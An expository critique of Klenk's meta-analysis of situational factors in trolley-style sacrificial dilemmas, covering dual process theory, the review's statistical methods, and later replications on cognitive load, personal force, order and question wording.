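# Michael Klenk's meta-analysis of situational factors in sacrificial moral dilemmas

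## The question Klenk asked and how he built the review

In a sacrificial dilemma, harming one person or a few would save a greater number. Over two decades of experiments, psychologists have found that people's answers shift with the wording, the language of the text, and how much alcohol the reader has drunk. For his systematic review and meta-analysis, *The Influence of Situational Factors in Sacrificial Dilemmas on Utilitarian Moral Judgments*, Klenk (2021) searched the literature for these experiments by fixed rules and averaged their results. He counted 36 influential factors in 53 articles (his method section gives 32), with a small to moderate effect on average. He concluded that controlled thinking drives approval of the sacrifice, that emotion can raise or lower approval depending on whether it is pleasant or unpleasant, and that a few factors seem to work through neither.

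Klenk is a philosopher at TU Delft, but the review began as his bachelor's thesis in psychology and is mainly about psychology. He wanted to know whether a popular theory of moral judgment correctly predicts the direction of each situational factor's effect.

### Switch and Push

Two cases dominate this research. In Switch, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you divert it onto another track, where it will kill one. In Push, you are standing on a footbridge beside a very large stranger, and the five will die unless you push him into the trolley's path, where his body will stop it. In both cases, acting kills one person and saves five, yet most people approve of acting in Switch and disapprove of it in Push.

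Philosophers used these cases first, and for a different purpose. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, wrote the original version, in which the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from a track with five men on it to a track with one. She contrasted the driver with a judge who can stop rioters from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Her paper has no footbridge case. Most of us would let the driver steer towards the one man but are appalled by the judge, and Foot was looking for the principle behind the difference. One candidate was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm that one foresees but wrong to aim at the same harm. Foot had once found the arguments for it conclusive, but she now preferred another account. The driver will injure someone whatever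 he does, so he should injure as few people as possible. The judge would be injuring someone in order to help others, and our duty not to injure people is generally stricter than our duty to help them.

Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, challenged this by handing the switch to a bystander. A bystander who does nothing lets five people die but kills nobody, so if killing one is worse than letting five die, he may not touch the switch, but Thomson thought he may. She then added the man on the footbridge, and everybody she asked said that pushing him would be wrong. She explained the difference by appeal to rights. In both cases the agent makes something that threatens five people threaten one instead, but pushing a man off a bridge infringes one of his rights, even if he lands unhurt, whereas diverting a trolley does not in itself infringe anyone's. Klenk writes that Thomson used Push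 to argue for rejecting utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. This description is incomplete. She did hold that rights can forbid an act that would save more lives, but she set out to explain why they do not also forbid turning the trolley.

Foot and Thomson took the verdicts as data for a moral theory. Joshua Greene, a psychologist with a background in philosophy, asked how people arrive at them. In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, Greene (2001) and four co-authors proposed that the thought of pushing someone to his death engages people's emotions in a way that the thought of hitting a switch does not. In each of two experiments, nine people judged 60 dilemmas inside a brain scanner. Dilemmas resembling Push produced more activity than dilemmas resembling Switch in areas that earlier research had linked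 to emotion. Participants also took longer to approve of Push-like acts than to reject them, as one would expect if approval meant overriding a feeling. In *Dual-process morality and the personal/impersonal distinction*, Greene (2009) conceded that critics had overturned his reading of the response times, though he still held that a substantial body of research supported his theory. The 2001 team called its conclusion "descriptive rather than prescriptive" and did not claim to have shown any judgment to be right or wrong.

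Psychologists borrowed the philosophers' vocabulary. In this literature, a "utilitarian" judgment approves of the sacrifice and a "deontological" judgment rejects it. The second term comes from deontology, the family of theories on which some acts are wrong even when they would do more good. Psychologists apply these labels based on a person's answer, whatever the reasons for it. Klenk points out that a person may decline to act simply because they are reluctant to intervene, not on principle. Similarly, Thomson approved of turning the trolley because of her views about rights, but an experimenter would have scored her answer as utilitarian.

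### Dual process theory and the three hypotheses

According to Greene's dual process theory, automatic emotional responses tend to produce deontological judgments, and controlled reasoning tends to produce utilitarian ones. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, Greene (2013) compared the moral brain to a camera with efficient but inflexible automatic settings and a flexible but inefficient manual mode. Klenk uses the common names System 1 for the automatic responses and System 2 for the controlled reasoning. On this theory, someone who reads Push feels immediate alarm at the shove and approves of it only if deliberate thought about the five lives overrides that reaction. Switch causes less alarm, so the reader approves more easily.

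Klenk contrasts Greene's theory with two older ones. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg put reasoning at the centre of moral judgment. Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist model treats intuition as the normal source of moral judgment and reasoning as the exception. On Greene's view, moral judgments regularly come from both, and an experimenter should be able to change people's answers by interfering with either.

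Critics had disputed this picture well before the review. Kahane (2012), in *On the Wrong Track*, argued that Greene had misinterpreted the evidence for tying a kind of process to a kind of verdict. Greene has moved as well. Greene (2023), in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow*, accepted that sacrificial dilemmas do not set a fast process against a slow one, but maintained that they engage distinct processes with conflicting emotional and rational outputs. Klenk tested the earlier version, from which he drew two predictions, and he added a third hypothesis that the theory does not predict:

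- **H1a:** when cognitive control is high, people make more utilitarian judgments.
- **H1b:** when affect (emotion or mood) is high, people make fewer.
- **H2:** when the agent intervenes directly on the person who comes to harm, people make fewer than when the agent intervenes on something else.

In his introduction, Klenk says that, according to the theory, utilitarian answers should become more frequent when people feel less *negative* affect, but he omits the word "negative" from H1b. The two versions predict opposite results for every experiment on good moods, because a cheerful reader has high affect but low negative affect. A finding that pleasant and unpleasant feelings have opposite effects on utilitarian answers therefore counts against H1b as written but fits the version in the introduction.

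He also assumes that a factor that activates one system inhibits the other. He lays out four combinations and marks two of them "impossible", a factor that activates both systems and a factor that inhibits both. This looks too strict, because one of the articles in his own sample, by Muda and colleagues (2018), reports in its title that reading dilemmas in a foreign language reduces both deontological and utilitarian tendencies. If the theory links each tendency to its own system, reading in a foreign language would be a factor that inhibits both.

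H2 came from a puzzling order effect. People who see Push before Switch often condemn acting in Switch too. Emotion or control does not obviously explain this, since earlier studies had found no difference in emotional involvement between the relevant dilemmas. Alex Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann had suggested in 2014 that people attend to where the agent intervenes, which is on the trolley in Switch and on the victim in Push. This explanation concerns how people represent causes, and they could reason the same way about matters with no moral content. Support for H2 would therefore mean that dual process theory is incomplete, but it would not show that the theory is wrong about the rest.

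### What counts as a situational factor

Klenk's review covers situational factors, which he defines as anything that can vary without changing which answer counts as utilitarian and which as deontological, except lasting traits of the person judging.

The type of action qualifies as a situational factor because killing one person to save five counts as utilitarian whether you pull a lever or push a stranger. Stress qualifies because it is temporary, and the wording of the case also qualifies. Psychopathy and intelligence fail the second condition because they are traits. Swapping the numbers, so that acting would kill five and save one, fails the first condition because acting would no longer serve the greater good.

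Some of the factors on Klenk's list fit the definition less clearly. One is the severity of the harm facing the people the agent could save, which ranges from non-lethal harm to death. If five people face broken legs and saving them means killing one person, killing no longer looks like the utilitarian choice. Whether this factor meets the definition therefore depends on how the experimenter sets the harm to the one person.

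Klenk left out traits to avoid an argument about whether utilitarianism is correct. Earlier studies had linked psychopathy to utilitarian judgments, and some readers took this as evidence against the theory. Klenk thought situational factors would not raise the same problem, because nobody would reject a moral theory on the grounds that people endorse it more often in a foreign language.

The definition requires only that the labels stay the same when a situational factor changes, so a factor can still be morally relevant. Klenk himself describes the content that experimenters vary as "morally irrelevant", but his list includes whether the agent intends the harm, uses the force of his own body, or is related to the people in danger. Foot took the doctrine of double effect seriously because intention might matter, and Thomson thought the shove was what makes Push wrong.

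### Finding the studies

Klenk searched five databases of psychology and philosophy in September 2018. Each record had to have "judgment" or "moral judgment" among its keywords and some form of "utilitarian" or "deontological" in any field. He combined these with four sets of other terms, some broad ("response", "time") and some naming manipulations he already knew about ("disgust", "odor", "foreign language", "ethanol"). The four searches returned 359, 99, 182 and 275 records, 915 in all, and he added 16 from other sources, mainly the reference lists of the papers he had found.

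Many of these were duplicates, and removing them left 372 articles. He dropped 295 at a first screening. The two biggest groups were 105 that contained no new measurements, such as reviews and discussions, and 100 in which he could not classify the available actions as utilitarian or deontological. Another 17 had not been peer reviewed, and 9 were not in English. He read the remaining 77 in full and dropped 24 more, nearly all because they did not test a situational factor. That left 53 articles containing 82 relevant studies. In the text, Klenk adds the 16 extra articles at the end, which would make 69, but the numbers add up only in the order shown in his flow diagram. A second person repeated the search, and a second coder checked a sample of the studies.

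Experimenters often run a manipulation check, a test of whether the treatment had its intended immediate effect, such as whether a sad film made its viewers sad. Klenk excluded studies that reported a failed check, because when such a study finds no change in moral judgment, nobody can tell whether sadness makes no difference or the film didn't work. The rule is reasonable, but it also removes studies that would mostly have shown no effect. Such results may already be underrepresented, because Klenk included only peer-reviewed articles and suspects that researchers in the field left null results unreported. His tally of exclusions has no line for failed checks, so readers cannot see how many studies he excluded for this reason.

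Klenk's search and inclusion rules also left out some studies he knew about, so his averages don't cover them. In his discussion he cites Chan and colleagues (2016), who found the foreign-language effect in only some dilemmas, and he treats their result as a failure to replicate. But their article lacks the asterisk that marks the analysed studies in his reference list, as does an article on order effects by Liao and colleagues (2012), which he cites in his introduction.

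### Sorting the factors

Klenk sorted the surviving factors in two ways, first by the system each presumably affects: System 1, System 2, or "other" where the original researchers could not connect it to either. He took these assignments from the studies, so if a team had set out to raise cognitive control, he recorded the factor as activating System 2. He compared the assignments with the textbook properties of the two systems, and his thesis supervisor, Dorothee Mischkowski, spot-checked them. No second rater went through the whole set, and Klenk did not calculate inter-rater reliability, the usual measure of how far independent coders agree. He admits that his sorting can be no better than the field's usual way of assigning factors to systems.

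Klenk's sorting of the factors is the weakest part of the design, because H1a and H1b depend on it and an ambiguous factor can count for or against the theory depending on where he places it. For example, his search grouped "ethanol" with "cognitive control" and "load", as one would expect for a drug that clouds deliberate thought. His later table lists alcohol among the factors that inhibit System 1, on the grounds that it lifts people's mood. Drinkers made more utilitarian judgments, which agrees with the theory under the second placement but would have contradicted it if he had placed alcohol under impaired control.

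The second classification is more straightforward, since it depends only on what the experimenters changed.

| Class | What the experimenters varied | Example | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | The state of the person judging | Cognitive load (a distracting mental task) | 35 |
| Presentation | The dilemma or the way people receive it | The language of the text | 35 |
| Sacrifice (within Presentation) | Features of whoever the action would harm | Whether the judge is the one to be sacrificed | 3 |
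| Victim(s) (within Presentation) | Features of those who come to harm if nobody acts | Whether they are related to the judge | 9 |

Klenk hoped that these classes would be useful in later experiments. For example, if people have a moral intuition that tracks the doctrine of double effect, it should respond to some Presentation factors, because changing the dilemma can change whether the agent aims at the harm. On Klenk's reasoning, the intuition should not respond to a distracting task or a bad mood, since these leave the dilemma unchanged. The classes are not always clearly distinct, though. Klenk puts time pressure under Presentation and cognitive load under Judge, even though researchers use both to keep people from thinking the case through.

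## The pooled results and the test of dual process theory

An experiment on drunkenness and an experiment on foreign languages can share an average only if their results are on the same scale. Klenk used the effect size *g*, the difference between two conditions measured in standard deviations. He took it from the original article or calculated it from the published statistics, except for three studies whose authors sent him figures on request. He then pooled the 82 studies with a random-effects model:

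observed effect in a study = μ + ε + ζ

Here μ is the average true effect across all studies, ε is a study's sampling error, and ζ is the difference between that study's true effect and the average. A fixed-effect model leaves out ζ because it treats every study as an estimate of the same true effect. Klenk thought that assumption was unreasonable for such different experiments. The choice of model also changes how much each study counts. In a fixed-effect model, a study of 1,000 people outweighs a similar study of 50 by about twenty to one. A random-effects model brings the weights closer together, which gives small studies more influence.

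### The average effect

The pooled effect was *g* = .40, with a 95% confidence interval from .35 to .46. Klenk's results section attributes this figure to a "fixed-effects model", but his notes on method show that it comes from the random-effects model. Results varied considerably between studies. Heterogeneity, or I², is the share of this variation that chance does not explain. It is calculated from the statistic Q, which adds up how far each study lies from the average relative to its precision. If chance were the only source of variation, Q for 82 studies would be about 81. Klenk's Q was 212.18, so I² was (212.18 − 81) / 212.18, or 61.8%.

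He then removed nine outliers, studies whose confidence interval did not overlap with that of the pooled effect. This lowered the average effect to .36 (.33 to .40) and I² to zero.

If half of the people in one condition approve of the sacrifice, an effect of .36 means that about 66% approve in the other. If only 20% approve in the first condition, about 32% approve in the second. These percentages come from a standard conversion, which assumes that attitudes follow a logistic distribution and multiplies *g* by about 1.81 to get the logarithm of an odds ratio. For comparison, Klenk estimated the difference between dilemmas like Push and dilemmas like Switch at .40, from eight articles.

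The drop in I² is weaker evidence of consistent effects than it looks. Klenk's rule removes the studies whose results are farthest from the average, and I² measures spread around the average, so removing them had to lower it. Taken literally, an I² of zero would also mean that alcohol, a foreign language and a distracting task all shift judgments by about the same amount.

The rule's second and more important effect is that it can discard large studies of an ineffective manipulation while keeping small ones. If a manipulation does nothing, a study of 1,100 people would have an interval extending about .12 on either side of zero, far below the pooled interval, and would be discarded. A study of 40 people would stay in because its interval would extend about .6 on either side.

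Something like this seems to have happened. For comparison, Klenk also ran a fixed-effect model and got .27 (.24 to .29). He does not say whether it included the outliers, but it almost certainly did. The two models give identical results when the estimated variation between true effects is zero, so a fixed-effect analysis of the remaining 73 studies would have given .36. Removing nine studies therefore raised the fixed-effect average by a third and widened its confidence interval, as one would expect if several of the nine were large studies with small effects.

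Klenk also looked for publication bias, which arises when studies with significant results are more likely to be published. Small studies produce scattered results, and if the low ones go unpublished, the published small studies will show larger effects than the large ones. Egger's test, which checks for this pattern, was highly significant (*p* < .0001). Klenk calls the evidence for publication bias considerable and adds that an overwhelming majority of the reported effects were significant, which fits his suspicion that null results went unreported. He asks readers to treat the overall effect as tentative, but he does not estimate how large it would be without the bias.

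### What Klenk averaged

Klenk's main table gives the direction and size of each factor's effect in separate columns, and every size is positive. Cognitive load, for example, has a minus sign and a size of .34, while cognitive control has a plus sign and a size of .24. The overall figure therefore appears to be an average of the sizes that ignores the direction of the effects.

Klenk seems to have pooled the sizes of the effects without their signs. He does not describe how he handled signs, but his other figures support this inference. Some of his System 2 factors raised utilitarian judgments and others lowered them, yet together they pooled to .35 with no heterogeneity. If he had kept the signs, these effects would have partly cancelled out. He might instead have counted an effect as positive whenever it agreed with dual process theory, but he could not have done this for the factors he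 classed as "other", which pooled to .45, because the theory predicts no direction for them.

An average of magnitudes is above zero even when there is no true effect. In an experiment with 50 people in each group and no true effect, the standard error of *g* is about 0.2, so the result will typically land a little above or below zero. Over many such experiments, the signed results average zero, but their magnitudes average about 0.16. If journals accepted only the significant results, the average magnitude would be about 0.47, which is higher than anything Klenk found for the literature as a whole. Real effects surely account for some of his .36, but a reader can't tell how much from that figure. His table also gives only one sign for each factor, so a reader can't tell whether the six studies of cognitive load agreed with one another.

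Averaging magnitudes also makes Egger's test harder to interpret. Estimates from small studies tend to fall further from zero in both directions, so when their signs are dropped, small studies show larger effects than big ones even if every result was published. This may explain some of the asymmetry that Klenk found.

The table has 35 rows, which matches neither of Klenk's two counts of the factors.

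### The three hypotheses

These are the rows of Klenk's table that bear most directly on H1a (cognitive control), H1b (affect) and H2 (where the agent intervenes):

| Factor | Utilitarian judgments | *g* | Studies | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive load | Fewer | .34 | 6 | 1,218 |
| Time pressure | Fewer | .35 | 3 | 1,358 |
| Stress | Fewer | .41 | 2 | 115 |
| Cognitive control | More | .24 | 2 | 316 |
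| Psychological distance | More | .54 | 3 | 195 |
| Positive affect | More | .39 | 5 | 604 |
| Sadness | Fewer | .21 | 2 | 239 |
| Disgust | More | .63 | 1 | 48 |
| Reduced emotion | Fewer | .38 | 2 | 64 |
| Causal role of the person sacrificed | As H2 predicts | .83 | 2 | 179 |

Klenk takes the pooled System 2 effect of .35 to vindicate H1a. But H1a predicts a direction, and the pooled effect would have been just as large if every factor had worked the opposite way. The evidence for H1a is the direction of the individual effects, most of which fit. Distraction, hurry and stress lowered utilitarian judgments, while cognitive control and psychological distance raised them. Time delay contradicts H1a if Klenk's tables are right. In the tables, giving people more time lowered utilitarian judgments by .63 in a single study of 120 people, but Klenk writes in the text that it raised them.

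The pooled estimate for the System 1 factors was .33, and Klenk again speaks of vindication, though his discussion is more cautious. Positive affect raised utilitarian judgments, contrary to H1b as he worded it, so he concludes that the effect depends on valence (whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant). He considers two other explanations: good moods might work by activating System 2, or the relevant feeling might be concern for the victims rather than affect in general.

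Klenk's table only partly fits the valence account. Sadness lowered utilitarian judgments but disgust raised them, although the disgust result comes from only 48 people. On Greene's theory, dampening people's emotions should have produced more utilitarian judgments, but it produced fewer. Klenk also lists physical coldness among the factors that lower utilitarian judgments, but in his table it raises them by .49. The table is probably right, since the title of the article on coldness in his sample includes the phrase "promotes utilitarian moral judgment".

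H2 rests on a large effect from only two studies, with 179 participants in total. These studies varied the causal role of the person sacrificed, and Klenk says the relevant studies controlled for other features such as personal force (the direct use of the agent's own muscles). He thinks it unlikely that causal role works through emotion or control, so he concludes that dual process theory is not a complete account of moral judgment. The pooled figure of .45 for "other" factors adds little to this argument, because most of those factors are unrelated to where the agent intervenes, and in a later table Klenk moves several of them, including intention and the severity of the harm, into System 1.

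Klenk says that his factors must be read as affecting judgments in "personal" dilemmas, those that resemble Push. This restriction applies to all three results, though the pooled figures don't show it. He draws this conclusion because only 16 of the 53 articles found that a factor changed judgments across dilemmas of both types, while another 21 found an effect that depended on the type of dilemma and 16 tested only personal dilemmas. Klenk marks only seven of the 35 rows as showing an effect across both types, and cognitive load, time pressure, stress and cognitive control are not among them.

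### A larger test of controlled thinking

A 2024 meta-analysis of 68 studies from 44 articles, with 14,003 participants, retested the claim behind H1a and found almost no effect. It covered four standard ways of encouraging or hindering controlled thinking. Cognitive load gives people a second task while they judge, such as memorising a pattern of dots. Depletion tires them beforehand, for instance by keeping them awake. Induction steers how they think, often through instructions to reason carefully or go with their gut. Time limits hurry them or make them wait.

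The average effect was *g* = 0.06, with a confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.12 (*p* = .057). By the same conversion as before, that would raise approval from 50% to just under 53%. Small published studies again showed suspiciously large effects. Trim-and-fill, a method that adds the results that seem to be missing and recalculates the average, lowered the estimate to −0.02.

Part of the gap between .35 and 0.06 comes from the coding. The 2024 analysis counted results that agreed with dual process theory as positive and contrary results as negative, which lowered the average. It also included 12 effects from unpublished work, such as theses, but these explain little of the gap, since the peer-reviewed effects alone averaged 0.08.

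Larger studies probably explain more. The new analysis included four experiments, with 2,264 participants, that were published in 2020, after Klenk's search ended in September 2018. It also included a 2015 experiment by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman that Klenk's list lacks. That experiment had 2,686 participants, more than the combined total for the studies in Klenk's table on cognitive load and time pressure.

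Klenk's System 2 group was also broader, since it included factors such as psychological distance and the medium of presentation. These extra factors cannot explain much of the gap, because his figures for cognitive load and time pressure alone were .34 and .35.

Defenders of the theory can reply that it should be tested only with personal dilemmas, as Greene and his colleagues recommended in 2008. Most of Klenk's effects came from such dilemmas, but in the 2024 analysis, studies that used only personal dilemmas found an average effect of 0.03. Defenders can also reply that the manipulations may not have changed how people thought. Studies with a successful manipulation check did show a significant effect of 0.11, though it did not differ reliably from the effect in the other studies. Controlled thinking may therefore have a small effect, about a third of the size Klenk reported.

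The 2024 analysis left out experiments on mood, so it does not bear on H1b, the claim about emotion. It leaves Klenk's mixed results on that claim unchanged.

### Separating the two inclinations

In an ordinary sacrificial dilemma, a person who approves of the sacrifice counts as both more utilitarian and less deontological. If a distracting task lowers approval, it may have weakened people's concern for the greater good or strengthened their aversion to harm. Process dissociation, which Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski brought to this field in 2013, measures the two inclinations separately.

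The method adds dilemmas in which the harmful act does not serve the greater good, such as diverting a trolley from one person onto five. Both inclinations favour refusing here, whereas in an ordinary dilemma only the deontological one does. Let U be the probability that concern for outcomes settles a person's answer, and D the probability that aversion to harm settles it when U does not. Then:

- refusals when harm does not serve the greater good = U + (1 − U) × D
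- refusals in ordinary dilemmas = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second line from the first gives U, and D follows. Suppose Anna and Ben each refuse in 40% of ordinary dilemmas. Anna refuses in 90% of the added dilemmas, so her U is .5 and her D is .8. Ben refuses in 60% of them, so his U is .2 and his D is .5. A conventional experiment would give them the same score, though both of Anna's inclinations are stronger.

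Klenk argued that the field needed this method, but noted that the studies which had used it had not reached very different results. Conway and Gawronski had found, in an experiment with 56 people, that memorising a string of characters lowered U. The 2024 meta-analysis pooled 12 such studies with 2,577 participants. It found an effect on U of 0.11 in the predicted direction, but the effect was not significant (*p* = .079). The interval ran from −0.01 to 0.23, which rules out an effect as large as the one Klenk reported for System 2 but not a modest one.

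Process dissociation still cannot show whether people refuse to cause harm because a norm forbids it or because they prefer not to act. *Third- and concerned-party positions in moral dilemmas* points out that trolley cases alone can't separate these two explanations. The CNI model is meant to separate them by adding dilemmas in which doing nothing would break a norm or produce the better outcome. It estimates a person's sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N) and general preference for inaction (I).

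Results with this model are hard to reconcile with Greene's theory. In *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reported on experiments in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to norms but didn't change their sensitivity to consequences. According to the theory, reflection should have done the reverse.

### Rival accounts and Greene's revision

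According to one rival account, people can care about how many lives are saved without deliberating. Białek and De Neys (2017), in *Dual processes and moral conflict*, gave people ordinary dilemmas and versions in which acting would kill more people than it saved. Even those who refused the sacrifice were less confident in the ordinary dilemmas, which suggests that they felt some inclination to save the larger number. Having to memorise a complex dot pattern did not weaken this effect, although it should have if noticing the greater good took effort. Białek and De Neys proposed a hybrid model, in which System 1 produces both a deontological and a utilitarian intuition.

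Zheng, Wang and Tian (2025), in *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*, tested this model on 102 students. In half of the dilemmas, the students chose whether to carry out the sacrifice themselves, and in the other half, whether to stop a friend from doing so. Under heavy load, students were more willing to carry out the sacrifice, the opposite of what Greene's theory predicts, but load made no difference when a friend was acting. Zheng and colleagues had predicted this pattern, reasoning that it takes effort to think about one's own responsibility for a death. But the hybrid model could also have explained the opposite result, since load can favour either intuition depending on which is stronger. To test the model properly, researchers would need to measure the strength of the intuitions independently.

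Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, object to the general method of testing the theory. Researchers who infer a process from an answer must assume that people use only these two kinds of reasoning, that each kind always favours the same option, and that nobody makes mistakes. If people sometimes make mistakes, a refusal could come from someone who reasoned as a utilitarian but chose the wrong option. Quinlan and Cohen argue that process dissociation and the CNI model rely on versions of the same assumptions. If they are right, the evidence for the theory is much weaker than it seems, but the 2024 null result is also weaker evidence against it, because it relied on the same labels.

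When Greene gave up the contrast between fast and slow in 2023, he based his case for two distinct processes mainly on evidence from patients with brain damage. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, who have blunted emotional responses, approve of sacrifices far more often than other people, while patients with damage to the hippocampus approve far less often. Quinlan and Cohen doubt that the first finding supports his case. They note that it comes from a study of six patients. They also note that critics took it as evidence against his theory, because the damage seemed to include an area he had linked to utilitarian judgment. Greene replied that the damage had removed the emotional response but spared the region used for reasoning.

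## Personal force, order, wording and language

Researchers who disagree about the processes behind moral judgment can still agree on which changes to a dilemma alter people's answers. Klenk's table covers four well-known changes: whether the agent uses force on the victim, which case people read first, how the question is phrased, and whether the text is in a foreign language. The evidence for these effects varies widely in quality, and his estimate of the effect of force is probably much too high.

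### Personal force

Pushing a man off a footbridge differs from hitting a switch in several ways at once. The agent stands close to the man, touches him and moves him with his own muscles. Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, separated these features by writing four versions of Push. In one, an agent called Joe pushes a workman off the bridge with his hands. In another he uses a pole, so he no longer touches the man. In the remaining two he drops the man through a trapdoor by hitting a switch, which is either beside the man or some distance away. People in public places in New York and Boston each read one version and rated the act from 1 to 9. (The article lists 620 participants, but the four groups add up to 468.)

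Distance and touch made no significant difference, but force did. People rated using the pole lower than using the nearby switch (*d* = .40; *d*, like *g*, is a difference in standard deviations). A second experiment, with 91 people, replaced the trolley with an overloaded speedboat. People rated pushing a passenger overboard with an oar lower than accelerating so that he fell off (*d* = .69).

In all of these cases the agent harms one person as a means of saving the others, so Greene and colleagues ran a further experiment with 366 people that varied force and intention separately. Ratings fell only when both were present, in a case where Joe shoves a man off a narrow footbridge to reach a switch behind him. When Joe runs for the switch and knocks the man off by colliding with him, people judged him no more harshly than in cases without force. The team concluded that force matters only when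 the agent intends the harm. Coding the shove as intended harm is debatable, though, because Joe needs the man out of the way but does not need him dead.

Klenk estimates the effect of personal force at 1.27, based on four studies with 663 participants. An effect of that size would cut approval from 50% to about 9%, by the conversion used earlier. It is three times as large as the effect in the 2009 trolley experiment.

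The figure is also hard to reconcile with his procedure. He labels the table as excluding outliers and reports that Q for the 73 remaining studies was 71.39, but four studies with 663 participants and an average effect of 1.27 would normally add more than 100 to Q by themselves. The standard errors may explain this, because he calculated some of them from *p* values. If an article reports only that *p* was below .01 and the reviewer enters .01, a large and precise effect looks imprecise and can then avoid exclusion as an outlier.

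A much larger replication gives a more believable estimate of the effect's size. In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) collected answers from 27,502 people in 45 countries and grouped the countries into three cultural clusters. They registered their analysis in advance and counted a Bayes factor above 10 as strong evidence for an effect and one below 1/10 as strong evidence against it. A Bayes factor above 10 means the data were over ten times more likely if the effect existed than if it did not.

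| Cluster | Force, trolley (*d*) | Force, speedboat (*d*) | Bayes factor for force × intention, trolley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Southern | 0.51 | 0.37 | 9.35 |
| Western | 0.29 | 0.27 | about 150 billion |

Personal force lowered ratings in every cluster, by amounts close to the original .40. In the main analysis, the interaction between force and intention was clear in the West, but results elsewhere were too inconclusive to confirm it or rule it out. That analysis excluded about 81% of the participants, mainly because more than half already knew dilemmas of this kind. When Bago and colleagues included everyone, the trolley cases gave strong evidence of the interaction in the Eastern cluster too, but the speedboat cases still did so only in the West.

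### Why force alone does not explain Push

Klenk estimates the whole difference between Push and Switch at .40, based on 1,271 participants. That is less than a third of his estimate for personal force, which is only one part of the difference. The effect of force could exceed the total only if some other feature of Push made the killing more acceptable, and it is hard to see which feature would. More likely, both estimates are inaccurate.

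The replication allows a rough check on Klenk's .40. In the Western cluster, ratings fell by 1.46 points on the nine-point scale between Switch and the version with a trapdoor and a nearby switch, and by another 0.59 when a pole replaced the trapdoor. Bago and colleagues found no evidence that touch matters, so the full difference between Switch and Push should be about two points, or one standard deviation. Force accounts for a little under a third of that difference, and somewhat over two fifths in the other clusters. Klenk's estimate may be too low because he removed outliers before calculating it, which would have excluded any large study that found a difference of a full standard deviation.

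He also gives reasons to doubt that personal force fully explains the difference. Nagel and Waldmann (2016) still found the difference in cases without personal force, and neither closeness nor touch explains it. Klenk thinks intention may be more basic, in line with Greene's proposal that people have an evolved inhibition against intentionally harming others. But the difference persisted when Waldmann and Dieterich (2007) held intention constant, which is one reason Klenk takes seriously the idea that people respond to where the agent intervenes.

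The replication can't separate the effect of intention from the effect of where the agent intervenes. Bago and colleagues attribute the 1.46-point drop to intention, because the victim's death is a side effect in Switch and a means in the trapdoor version. But the agent also acts on the trolley in Switch and on the victim in the trapdoor version, so the drop could equally come from that difference.

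All of these results concern what people say about imaginary cases. *Beyond Hypotheticals*, a preprint, examined a real sacrificial choice. Participants acted the same way whether the situation was personal or impersonal, although their answers to hypothetical dilemmas did predict their actions.

### Order

Experimenters test for an order effect by giving two groups the same text, one with Push first and the other with Switch first, and comparing their answers. Across five studies with 1,042 participants, Klenk found an effect of .45, with fewer utilitarian judgments when Push came first. If 80% of people approve of Switch when they read it first, an effect of that size would mean that about 64% approve of it when they read Push first.

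Klenk describes the order effect as a consistent finding and cites work going back to Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996). He also cites Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), who looked for order effects in professional philosophers as well as in other people. Philosophers are a useful group to test because many of them know both cases and have argued about them. Klenk did not include Schwitzgebel and Cushman's article in his analysis, so his estimate of .45 does not draw on it.

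Klenk added H2 because he doubts that emotion or cognitive control explains the order effect. A wish to be consistent doesn't seem to be enough to explain it either. That wish may lead people who have just condemned killing one to save five to condemn it again, but it should also lead people who approve of Switch first to approve of Push, and Klenk mentions no such shift.

Wiegmann and Waldmann propose that people attend to where the agent intervenes, which could explain a one-way order effect. Push directs attention to what the agent does to the victim, and a reader may carry this focus over to Switch, where the agent's act also leads to a death. A reader who starts with Switch is thinking about the trolley, but this doesn't help them see the shove as anything other than an act on a person.

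Order also affects measurements of the other factors. In an experiment where everyone judges both cases, people who see Push first will judge the two more alike. Greene and colleagues avoided this by giving each person a single case. Bago and colleagues always showed the speedboat case after the trolley case, and they suggest this might be why force and intention interacted less strongly in the speedboat case.

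### Wording

Klenk uses the term "action framing" for whether the question presents the option as doing something, as when participants are asked whether to push the man rather than whether to refrain from pushing him. Presenting the option as an action lowered utilitarian judgments by .46 in three studies with 956 participants. According to the title of one article in his sample, by Pastötter and colleagues (2013), the influence of mood on moral judgment depends on the "decision frame", so some of the results on mood may hold for only one way of asking the question.

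Klenk uses the term "action choice" for the difference between asking people whether they would do something and asking whether it is acceptable. He reports a figure of .36 for it, from two studies with 760 participants. The figure has a plus sign in the table, but the table does not show which question produced more utilitarian answers.

Later work makes the direction of this effect doubtful. Carron, Brigaud and colleagues (2024), in *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas*, asked 334 French psychology students both questions about Push and two similar dilemmas. The students were less willing to carry out the sacrifice than to call it appropriate, with averages of 2.29 and 2.61 on a six-point scale. The paper also describes an earlier experiment with the CNI model in which people who had to choose an action had a stronger preference for inaction than people who made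 a judgment, but were less sensitive to norms. In an ordinary dilemma, a stronger preference for inaction makes the sacrifice less likely and lower sensitivity to norms makes it more likely, so the result may depend on the case.

Carron and colleagues mainly tested whether the story matters. Half of the students read the usual scenario before the questions, and the other half saw only the questions. Reading the scenario raised willingness to act by half a point but did not change judgments of appropriateness. Unlike the questions alone, the scenario states that pushing the man is the only way to save the five. Students who read it found it more plausible that the sacrifice would work and that there was no alternative, which accounted for about a sixth of the scenario's effect on willingness to act. The students always judged appropriateness before rating their willingness, so the first answer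 may have influenced the second.

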